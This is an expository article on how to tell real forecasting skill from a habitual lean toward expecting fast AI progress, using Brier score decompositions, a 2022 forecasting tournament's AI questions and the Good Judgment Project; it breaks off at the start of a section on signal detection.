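# Telling forecasting skill from a lean toward fast progress in predictions about AI

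## How a lean can win a forecasting contest

In predictions about artificial intelligence, forecasting skill is the ability to tell which advances will happen by a given date. A lean is a steady tendency to expect faster or slower progress than other forecasters do, whatever the question. The two are easy to confuse in a record of past forecasts. A group that habitually expects fast progress will score well when AI advances quickly, whether or not it can tell which advances are coming, and badly when AI stalls. Weather forecasters, climate scientists and people who judge fund managers have all faced versions of this problem, and most of what they learned starts with the question of how to grade a forecast.

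### Grading a probability

Contestants in a forecasting tournament usually give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an AI system will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A single outcome can't show whether such a forecast was right, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. So the organisers need a rule that turns each probability and its outcome into a penalty, which they average over many questions.

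*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the scoring rule now called the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each one, whether or not the event happens.

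The squaring matters because it makes the score *proper*. A score is proper, in the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the probability she actually holds. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Suppose she believes p and reports q. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

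Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second is zero when she reports her belief and positive otherwise. If she believes 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, she would do better to exaggerate, because reporting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30.

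Properness concerns the expected score, though, and a contest usually rewards rank. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the World Cup prediction tournaments of the mathematics department at York, where contestants lying second or third near the end had good reason to give bolder probabilities than they believed. In 2010, MacKay was leading with a few games to go and became more cautious to protect his lead. Where only first place counts, extreme forecasts can improve a contestant's chance of winning, even if they sometimes lead to finishing last.

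A good Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often events occur, so about 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Another who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the forecasts are far too close to 50%. The second forecaster still gets the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25 (lower is better).

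A lean doesn't affect how a forecaster ranks events, because adding ten percentage points to every probability leaves their order unchanged. For the same reason, a measure that looks only at order gives forecasters a poor incentive. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that measures of discrimination are not proper, so a forecaster can misstate every probability without getting a worse score. A lean does change the Brier score, but whether it improves or worsens the score depends on what happens next.

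### Ten events and two groups

In a hypothetical contest, two groups forecast ten events, each of which would count as fast progress in AI if it happened by its deadline. Group F expects fast progress and gives each event a 70% chance, while Group S expects slow progress and gives each a 30% chance. Neither group has any idea which events are more likely than others.

Suppose eight of the ten events happen. F scores 0.09 on each of those eight and 0.49 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.17. S scores 0.49 on the eight and 0.09 on the two, for an average of 0.41, so F wins by a wide margin. If only two of the ten happen, the averages swap and S wins. If five happen, both groups average 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% throughout. Each further event that happens lowers F's average by 0.04 and raises S's by 0.04, so the result depends only on how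 many of the ten events happen.

Another group, D, sorts the events as well as two piles allow. It gives 80% to five of them and 20% to the other five, and an event in the 80% pile fails to happen only if all five in the 20% pile also fail to happen.

| Events that happen | Group F (70% on all) | Group S (30% on all) | Group D (sorts, no lean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
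| 2 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

D is the only group that can tell one event from another, but it loses to F in the fast period and to S in the slow period. Anyone who read only the top row would choose a group without that ability.

A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this. It removes the incentive to misreport a belief, but F already reports the 70% that F believes, and the score doesn't depend on how F formed that belief.

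### What a win can mean

When one real group beats another on a set of AI questions, there are three possible explanations. The group may have been better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. It may have had a correct view of the general pace of progress. Or the period the questions covered may have happened to favor its forecasts.

Better discrimination is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because the record itself would show it. The winners' probabilities should be higher on the events that happened than on the events that did not, by a wider margin than the losers' were. F's record does not show this wider margin. The check needs questions that came out both ways, so if every event on the list happened, the record holds no information about discrimination.

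A lean that comes from a correct view of the pace of progress is harder to judge, and it shouldn't be dismissed as bias. A person who moves to a rainy city and forecasts a 70% chance of rain every morning can't tell which days will be wet, but does know something true about the climate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits the people with good records on AI capabilities with a simple method. They took seriously the graphs on which exponential growth appears as a straight line, even when the line led somewhere that sounded like science fiction. A forecaster who uses this method has a reason to lean fast, and will do so on every question the trend affects. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the previous year's faster trend would continue or fall back, and that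 Todd's own forecasts often fell between the two. Forecasters who answered that question correctly for good reasons deserved to beat those who got it wrong.

But someone who always expects fast progress would have given the same probabilities. If F arrived at 70% by studying investment and computing power, and a rival arrived at 70% because technology is exciting, both score 0.17 when eight events happen. Since the scores cover only one period, with one pace of progress, we can't tell from them how either forecaster would have responded to evidence of a slowdown, and that response is what separates knowledge from habit.

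Luck plays a larger part than most people expect, even apart from the effect of the period a contest covers. MacKay calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten points on evenly balanced questions loses an average of 0.01 per question to an imaginary rival who knows the true chances. The swing from chance on a single question is about ten times larger, so the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of finishing ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400. MacKay himself won in 2010 by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, but by his rule of thumb a winner needs about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best. He concludes that he probably got lucky.

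MacKay also gives a direct way to judge the gap between two forecasters. The gap's standard deviation, or its typical variation from chance, is at most the typical difference between their probabilities divided by the square root of the number of questions. F and S differ by 0.4 on ten questions, so the limit is about 0.13. Luck begins to look implausible only when the gap passes twice that, roughly 0.25, and F's lead was 0.24.

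That calculation also treats the questions as independent, which questions about AI progress are not. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, warns that tournaments on one topic have highly correlated questions by design, and that treating them as independent risks overstating how significant a result is. In the ten-event example, if each event independently has a 50% chance, eight or more will happen about one time in eighteen. Now suppose that a single coin toss decides between a fast period, in which each event has an 80% chance, and a slow one, in which each has a 20% chance. Before the toss, each event still has a 50% chance, but eight or more will happen about one time in three, which makes F's win much less surprising.

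The best-known real case of a forecaster getting lucky with the period comes from economics. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing scarcity, bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of five metals (chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) would cost more after inflation in ten years' time. It cost much less, so Simon won, and textbooks and newspaper columns have retold the bet ever since, often as proof that human ingenuity beats scarcity. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods. The decade that began in 1980 was among the fifteen worst for him. *Better lucky than good* (2022) analyzes the bet as a financial trade, using what each man could have known in 1980, and also finds that Ehrlich should win more often than not if he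 builds the basket carefully.

These figures don't prove Ehrlich right about scarcity. Ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years of prices, so the 98 periods contain only about ten separate decades' worth of evidence. Kiel and colleagues also cite an earlier count by decade, in which Simon would have won five of ten bets by large margins and would also have won a single bet covering the whole century. A safer conclusion is that the original wager, on five metals over ten years, was a single data point that people mistook for a verdict on two views of the world.

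### The groups in AI forecasting

Comparisons in AI forecasting mostly involve four groups. AI researchers and other domain experts are included for their knowledge of the field, and superforecasters for their record. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic predictions, which found subject specialists barely more accurate than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock later identified a small set of people who were good at forecasting and called them superforecasters. The third group, leaders of AI companies, make public predictions about a subject in which they have an obvious commercial interest. Members of the public serve as a reference point.

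These groups lean by different amounts, in a fairly clear order. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel that answers monthly questions about AI. The panel's median expert expected much less progress than company leaders did and much more than the public did. Superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, but where they differed, experts tended to expect more. This resembles the ten-event example, with several degrees of lean between F and S. During a stretch of fast progress, the groups that expected more would tend to be more accurate, even if nobody in any group could tell which events were more likely than others.

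People already use the recent forecasting record to decide whom to believe about larger matters. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is sceptical that AI will soon automate its own development and shortly afterwards far surpass human abilities, but grants that the record on capabilities seems to favour the people who believe this. Williams takes the record to support them on direction but leaves speed and scale open, and a win that came from a lean can justify little more than that. The people Williams describes expect the turning point within a few years, whereas the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the arrival of AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at 2050. Governments consult such experts, and in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*,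 Alexander (2026) expects that good forecasts of AI could quickly feed into AI policy and grantmaking. Alexander also reports that top forecasters have predicted too slow a pace for AI every year, and that some experts nonetheless deny there is a problem.

A good forecasting record in one area may also not carry over to another. Nardo reviews a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026, and finds that its technical predictions held up (chatbots turning into agents, the size of the largest training run in 2024) while its political and cultural ones mostly failed. There was no great surge of AI propaganda, and the internet did not split into ideological blocs. Kokotajlo may have knowledge of technology that doesn't extend to politics, as Nardo concludes, or he may have expected upheaval in general and been right in the one domain where it came. The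 second explanation also fits the misses on Nardo's list, which are predictions of large changes that did not happen.

A similar pattern appeared in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On AI, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to what then happened. On green technology, the experts again expected faster progress, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32, and the actual figure was 0.01. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so these results don't show that any individual habitually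 expects fast progress. They do fit the idea that insiders tend to expect their own field to move quickly, and that how skilled they look then depends on how quickly it does.

The organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose long-range views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, with 38 of the 172 questions settled, correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were close to zero. One question still open is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%.

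## AI experts and superforecasters on four AI questions in the 2022 tournament

The published figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allow a rough test of where the AI experts' lead over the superforecasters came from. The test uses a weather-forecasting formula that splits the Brier score into parts, and a way of comparing probabilities that makes a lean easy to see.

### Who took part and what they forecast

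The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, who wrote up its biological questions with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) swaps the two numbers, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so Williams's count must be right. The superforecasters had either received that label in a 2015 study or done very well in later tournaments held by Good Judgment Inc. The institute recruited the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk.

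Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams that compared forecasts and wrote up the strongest arguments for high and low answers. The organisers rewarded accuracy and also gave prizes for good written reasons. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for such questions the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

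Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over the four months. So the gap between the groups can't be due to one side never having heard the other's arguments.

Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension questions on long passages). Scores on all three rose higher than either group had expected. A fourth question asked when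 an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question. Each penalty in the table is the squared difference between that probability and 1. This calculation simplifies each question to a yes-or-no event.

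| Question | AI experts | Penalty | Superforecasters | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

The experts' Brier score of 0.58 is better than the superforecasters' 0.82, but both are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question.

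### Dividing the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate a forecaster's calibration from their ability to sort events. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) gives a compact version of the derivation.

Take one forecaster's record and sort it into piles, so that each pile holds all the events that received the same probability f. Let o be the fraction of events in a pile that happened. The average penalty in that pile is

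o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

This is the same algebra that proves the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency o in place of the forecaster's belief. The term (f − o)² is the pile's calibration error. The term o(1 − o) would remain even if the forecaster had stated exactly the right frequency, and it is largest when half of the pile's events happened.

Now average over all the piles, giving bigger piles more weight. Let b be the fraction of all the events that happened. Because the average of o across the piles is b, the average of o(1 − o) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (o − b)². The Brier score is therefore

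average of (f − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b)

Murphy called the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Reliability* is calibration error, so a high value is bad despite the name. *Resolution* is high when the piles differ in how often their events happened, which means the forecaster separated more likely events from less likely ones. Higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

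The case in the earlier ten-event contest where eight events happened shows how the parts work. All five events that Group D put at 80% happened, as did three of those it put at 20%. Group F gave every event a 70% probability, and Group S gave every event 30%.

| Group | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| S | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
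| D | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

F scores better than D only because of its reliability, since it forecast 70% and 80% of the events happened. D is the only group with any resolution. Bröcker (2018), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls one forecaster *sufficient* for another if we could imitate the second forecaster's record by relabelling the first one's forecasts or adding randomness to them. D is sufficient for F, because replacing each of D's forecasts with 70% gives F's. Bröcker shows that the sufficient forecaster always has at least as much resolution as the other, but can still score worse if its forecasts are poorly calibrated, as D does here.

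Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a lack of information. If we replace each forecast with the frequency observed in its pile, D's 80% becomes 100% and D's 20% becomes 60%, which lowers D's score to 0.12. F's 70% becomes 80%, which lowers F's score only to 0.16, so D now has the better score.

The events in all four AI questions happened, so b is 1 and uncertainty is zero. Resolution is also zero, because every pile contains only events that happened, however we sort them. Each group's whole score is therefore reliability, which is 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The correction that improved D's score would change all eight forecasts to 100% and give both groups a score of zero. The experts may have been better than the superforecasters at predicting which advances would come, but we can't tell from four events that all happened.

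### Forecasts of a number or a date

For the four questions, participants gave probability distributions over possible benchmark scores or dates rather than yes-or-no answers. The chance of any exact score is tiny, so the published percentages presumably give the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one (or, for the Olympiad, at least as early).

That makes the four events true by construction, because the outcome sets the threshold. The score therefore did not penalize forecasters for expecting too much progress. A forecaster who had been certain of perfect marks on every benchmark and a gold medal in 2023 would have received a Brier score of zero, the best possible. The Brier score is proper for an event defined in advance, but not for one defined by the outcome.

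The 50% yardstick is too strict for the same reason. If a forecaster's distributions are perfectly calibrated, the chances they gave to "at least this high" will be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the average penalty will be one third. That makes 0.33 a fairer comparison than 0.25. Both groups did worse than 0.33 as well, so the conclusion that they expected too little progress still holds.

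Bröcker lists the *continuous ranked probability score*, which suits distributions. It adds up the Brier penalties for predicting whether the result would pass each possible cutoff. Suppose a benchmark result is 70 points, and three forecasters were certain of 60, 80 and 100. Their scores are 10, 10 and 30, so an overestimate of 30 points gets three times the penalty of an overestimate of 10. Under the simplified calculation, the forecaster who said 60 would have received the worst possible penalty and the other two none.

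Bröcker also proves that every strictly proper score for questions with a finite list of answers divides into the same three parts. Someone with the full distributions could therefore repeat Murphy's calculation using cutoffs on both sides of each result, and leaning too far toward fast progress would worsen a forecaster's score. The experts would probably still score better on these four questions, because both groups expected too little progress and the experts expected more than the superforecasters did.

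### Why resolution is hard to measure

Questions that came out both ways would make resolution measurable in principle. In practice the estimate is fragile, and a lean can distort it.

No two of the eight probabilities above are equal, so each would form its own pile. The observed frequency in a pile of one event is always 0% or 100%, so every forecaster, even one who guesses at random, would appear to have the highest resolution that the questions permit. The usual remedy is to group the forecasts into bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2018) explains that forecasts within a band differ, so the three parts may no longer add up to the actual Brier score. Two extra terms can account for the difference.

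A more serious problem is that the bands can make a lean toward fast progress look like discrimination. AI systems could easily have missed gold at the Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any a system had solved before. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, the systems would probably not have won gold.

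Suppose AI had missed the gold medal and the three benchmark results had stayed the same. Both groups had rated gold as the least likely of the four outcomes, so both would have ranked the miss below all the successes. If the forecasts are sorted into ten equal probability bands, the experts' 8.6% for gold is alone in the lowest band, while the superforecasters' 2.3% shares that band with their 7.2% and 9.3%. The experts' resolution would be 0.19, the maximum for those outcomes, and the superforecasters' would be 0.02. A reader of these scores would conclude that the experts were far better at telling the outcomes apart, although both groups had ranked the miss last.

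Small samples also inflate the estimate of resolution. If a forecaster scatters 38 forecasts at random across ten bands, on questions where half of the events happen, events will happen more often in some bands than in others by chance alone, and the estimated resolution will average about 0.06 out of a possible 0.25. Chance inflates the estimate of calibration error by a similar amount, so the two errors roughly cancel in the total and go unnoticed.

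Siegert tested Ferro and Fricker's 2012 correction for this bias in 100 trials, each with 250 simulated forecasts and a true resolution of 0.029. The ordinary estimate of resolution was too high by 0.003 on average, and the correction removed about nine tenths of that error. But results still varied from trial to trial by about 0.008, more than a quarter of the true value. With 38 questions, the variation would be about two and a half times as large, or most of the true value. The correction also can't reduce the bias from bands that hold a single forecast.

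### Measuring the average miss directly

In 1982 the psychologist Frank Yates divided the Brier score in a way that needs no bands. His version uses averages and variances over the whole record:

Brier = (average forecast − b)² + variance of forecasts + b(1 − b) − 2 × covariance

The first term, which statisticians call *calibration in the large*, measures whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. The covariance measures how closely the forecasts followed the outcomes. It equals b(1 − b) times the gap between the forecaster's average probability for events that happened and for events that didn't, so it directly measures discrimination. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast changes the first term but not the covariance.

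In the eight-event case, Group D's average forecast was 50% and the average outcome was 80%, which worsened its score by 0.09. Almost all of D's calibration error of 0.10 therefore came from misjudging the general pace. D's sorting improved its score by 0.03, after subtracting the penalty for the extra variance. Misjudging the pace worsened F's score by only 0.01, and sorting did not improve it.

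On the four AI questions, the square of the average miss was 0.57 for the experts and 0.81 for the superforecasters. That difference, 0.247, is slightly larger than the gap between their Brier scores, 0.235, because the experts' forecasts varied more from question to question, which offset a little of their advantage. Murphy's formula attributes the gap to calibration error, and Yates's narrows this to the average level of the forecasts.

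The experts lost points by varying their forecasts, and Hebling Vieira's rearrangement of Yates's terms shows why. In this arrangement, a perfect forecaster's predictions match the average and spread of the outcomes and correlate perfectly with them. All four outcomes were successes, so they had no spread, and any variation between forecasts counts as error. The experts therefore scored worse for rating the Olympiad as harder than the reading test, although that was a reasonable belief in 2022. Covariance is zero for both groups, so Yates's version, like Murphy's, can't show which group discriminated better.

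### A nearly uniform shift

The averages don't show whether the experts were more hopeful than the superforecasters by a similar amount on every question or much more hopeful on just one or two. The difference ranges from 6 percentage points on the Olympiad to 23 on QuALITY. Percentage points are a poor scale for this comparison, though, because a forecast of 2% can't go much lower.

A better scale is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% corresponds to odds of one to three, or 0.33. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, 25% has −1.1 and 75% has +1.1. Evidence adds up on this scale, because by Bayes' rule a new piece of evidence raises or lowers someone's log-odds by an amount that depends on the evidence and not on where that person started.

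| Question | Experts' lead in percentage points | Experts' lead in log-odds | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.1 | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| MMLU | 17.8 | 1.46 | 4.3 |
| QuALITY | 23.4 | 1.12 | 3.1 |
| Olympiad gold | 6.3 | 1.39 | 4.0 |

On this scale the leads are much more alike, between about 1.0 and 1.5. Adding the average lead of 1.23 to each of the superforecasters' log-odds shows how much a constant shift explains. Their forecasts become 26% for MATH, 21% for MMLU, 46% for QuALITY and 7.5% for Olympiad gold, each within five percentage points of the experts' figure. The shifted forecasts have a Brier score of 0.58, the same as the experts', so a constant shift that ignores the content of the questions is enough to reproduce the experts' advantage. Using the average lead guarantees that the two sets agree on average, so only the close match between individual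 forecasts is informative.

The two groups ranked the four questions in nearly the same order. Both thought a result this strong was most likely on QuALITY and least likely on the Olympiad. They differed only on the order of MATH and MMLU, and since both of those results occurred, neither ranking proved better.

Psychologists use the same scale to study calibration in individuals. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. The researchers fitted two numbers to each person's answers, one for a uniform shift up or down and one for a tendency to answer too close to 0% or 100%. The novices had almost no shift, but their answers were far too extreme. The fitted curve implies that when they said 90%, they were right about two times in three.

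One group then practised with an AI system that displayed cautious probabilities. Afterwards, the group's calibration error on images judged without the AI fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, but its members did not clearly improve more than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. So one group can become better calibrated than another without becoming better at distinguishing cases. The researchers could show this because half of the cells were cancerous and each person made more than 200 unaided judgments across the phases they compared, a variety that the four AI questions lack.

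### Habit or knowledge

A steady habit of expecting fast progress would produce a shift of this kind, but so would a sound understanding of AI as a whole. In Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments, forecasters who expected powerful AI sooner pointed to impressive recent results and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems as developers add computing power and data. Their opponents replied that scaling laws might stop holding and that this reasoning gave too much weight to the last few years. Anyone with good grounds for believing that scaling would continue should have raised all four forecasts. If the experts knew of one piece of evidence that was relevant to every question and 3.4 times as likely in a world of fast progress as in a world of slow progress, it would produce a shift of 1.23 in log-odds.

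Detailed technical knowledge would tend to make the experts' leads over the superforecasters uneven, because it would raise some forecasts and lower others. An expert might know, for example, that a particular reading test was nearly solved, or that competition mathematics needed a method nobody had found. The modest unevenness in the table could reflect a little of this knowledge, but with only four questions it could just as well be noise.

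The tournament's unresolved questions provide a partial test of whether knowledge of AI led to the higher forecasts, because experts from other fields answered some of the AI questions too. If it did, those experts should have answered more like superforecasters. On the question about Nick Bostrom affirming that artificial general intelligence exists, the median probability for 2050 was 46% among AI experts, 45.5% among all the experts who answered, and 20.5% among superforecasters. On the date when a system would first pass a demanding set of tests for advanced AI, the AI experts and the full group of experts both had a median of 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. Specialist knowledge of AI therefore doesn't seem to explain why experts expected more from AI by mid-century.

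For 2030, the nearest date, the AI experts did differ from the other groups. Their median on the Bostrom question was 9%, compared with 3% for all experts and 1% for superforecasters. Of the dates asked about, 2030 is also the closest to the period covered by the four questions with known answers. However, only five AI experts answered, and they are also counted in the full group of 12 to 15 experts, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

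Recruitment alone could have produced a lean toward fast progress. When a reader asked about the biological experts, Bridget Williams acknowledged that several recruitment channels were close to effective altruism or to work on existential risk. The institute's team therefore expected its biological experts to worry more about catastrophes than attendees at a typical health security conference would. If the team recruited its AI experts through similar channels, it may have recruited people who already expected powerful AI soon.

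Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. If worry about AI came from a general habit of expecting rapid change, their short-range forecasts should have stood out too. Worrying about AI is different from expecting it to advance quickly, though the two often go together. A lean toward fast progress that appears only in long-range forecasts would not explain a lead on questions with answers by 2025.

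### When progress was slow

The tournament also covered fields in which progress was slow, and the groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

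So the experts' lead on AI did not reflect a large general advantage. We would expect parity if a lean toward fast progress gained points on some questions and lost them on others, but also if most of the questions were too easy to separate the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which is partly why two simple algorithms did well. If one group gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Even dozens of questions like that would affect the comparison far less than one AI question.

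On the climate questions about hydrogen and carbon capture, as on AI, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their climate forecasts were further from the outcome. Hadshar reports that experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters on most questions in the tournament. A simple preference for larger numbers can't explain the hydrogen forecasts, though, because faster progress meant a lower price and the experts gave the lower estimate.

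Two climate questions are still weak evidence, and the AI and climate experts may have been entirely different people. Perhaps the AI experts understood their field and the climate experts misjudged theirs. The group results fit that explanation about as well as they fit a shared tendency to predict fast progress.

### What individual records could show

The results above mostly describe group medians, which can hide disagreement within a group. Suppose five experts give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 80%. If the event happens, the median of 20% makes the group look confidently wrong, although two of the five expected it. The AI experts' median on the Bostrom question may likewise represent few of them, because the spread of their forecasts roughly tripled over the tournament. The spread among superforecasters fell by 42%.

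Medians from small groups are also unstable. Five AI experts in the main tournament gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in a later survey, without rewards for accuracy, the median was 5%. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The people answering also varied from question to question because many questions were optional. For example, participants had to answer only three of the 14 questions on biological risks.

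The medians of the tournament's participants were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because people's separate mistakes partly cancel when we combine their forecasts. But a lean that most members share doesn't cancel, so group medians are useful for detecting a lean but poorly suited to measuring any individual's ability to tell one event from another.

A better test would measure how much faster than average each participant who answered both AI and climate questions expected progress to be in each field. If a general lean toward fast progress explains the results, people who expected faster AI progress than average would also expect faster progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. They would be more accurate than average on AI and less accurate on climate. If knowledge of AI explains the results, a person's expectations in one field would do little to predict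 their expectations in the other. AI experts would do better than superforecasters on AI questions and about as well on climate questions.

A person with good general judgment would have expected more than others did from AI and less from green hydrogen. Neither group's median forecasts fit this pattern in 2022, but some individuals' forecasts may have.

This comparison would be noisy for any one participant. Earlier work cited in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* suggests that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgments, and only 38 questions had answers by mid-2025. Pooling the participants would help, since a weak link between optimism about AI and optimism about climate technology could show up across many people even when each person's record is too short to reveal it.

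## Bias, information and noise in the Good Judgment Project

Unlike the set of four AI questions, the tournaments that produced the first superforecasters had hundreds of questions, including many about events that happened and many about events that didn't. This gave researchers enough data to estimate how much of a winning group's advantage came from a lean toward one outcome.

### The superforecasters' record

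The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran geopolitical forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. Satopää (2023) reports totals of more than 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts in *Bias, Information, Noise*, a talk on the results. One question asked whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

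The Good Judgment Project, whose members included Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, produced the best forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning. After the first year, it put the top 2%, the 60 original superforecasters, in five teams of their own.

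In the second year, superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, their average Brier score in the first week was 0.125, against 0.20 for trained members of ordinary teams and 0.23 for untrained people working alone. In the last week the scores were 0.035, 0.08 and 0.13. (Mellers and colleagues use a version of the score that comes out twice as large.) The superforecasters also put in far more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

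If the top 2% of forecasters had merely been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average in the second year. It didn't, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a lean toward expecting no change could also have kept their accuracy high. On the questions that researchers later analysed in detail, the status quo held about four times in five, so someone who habitually expected nothing to change would have done well in both years.

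The project compared calibration and discrimination separately. Superforecasters did better on both than trained members of ordinary teams, and Mellers and colleagues attribute much of their accuracy to higher resolution, the part of Murphy's formula that rewards sorting. This is evidence that more than a lean explains their advantage. However, the calibration measure could not have detected a lean toward change, because it grouped forecasts by confidence in whichever answer the forecaster thought more likely. A 30% chance of change therefore counted as 70% confidence in no change. A forecaster who puts every chance of change ten percentage points too high would look overconfident when saying 70%, because change happens 60% of the time, and underconfident when saying 30%, because change happens 20% of the time. The measure groups these forecasts together, so the errors can cancel and make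 the forecaster look perfectly calibrated.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory provides separate measures of a lean and the ability to discriminate. It assumes that a person answering a yes-or-no question reduces the evidence to a single quantity, its strength, and says yes if that strength passes some threshold.

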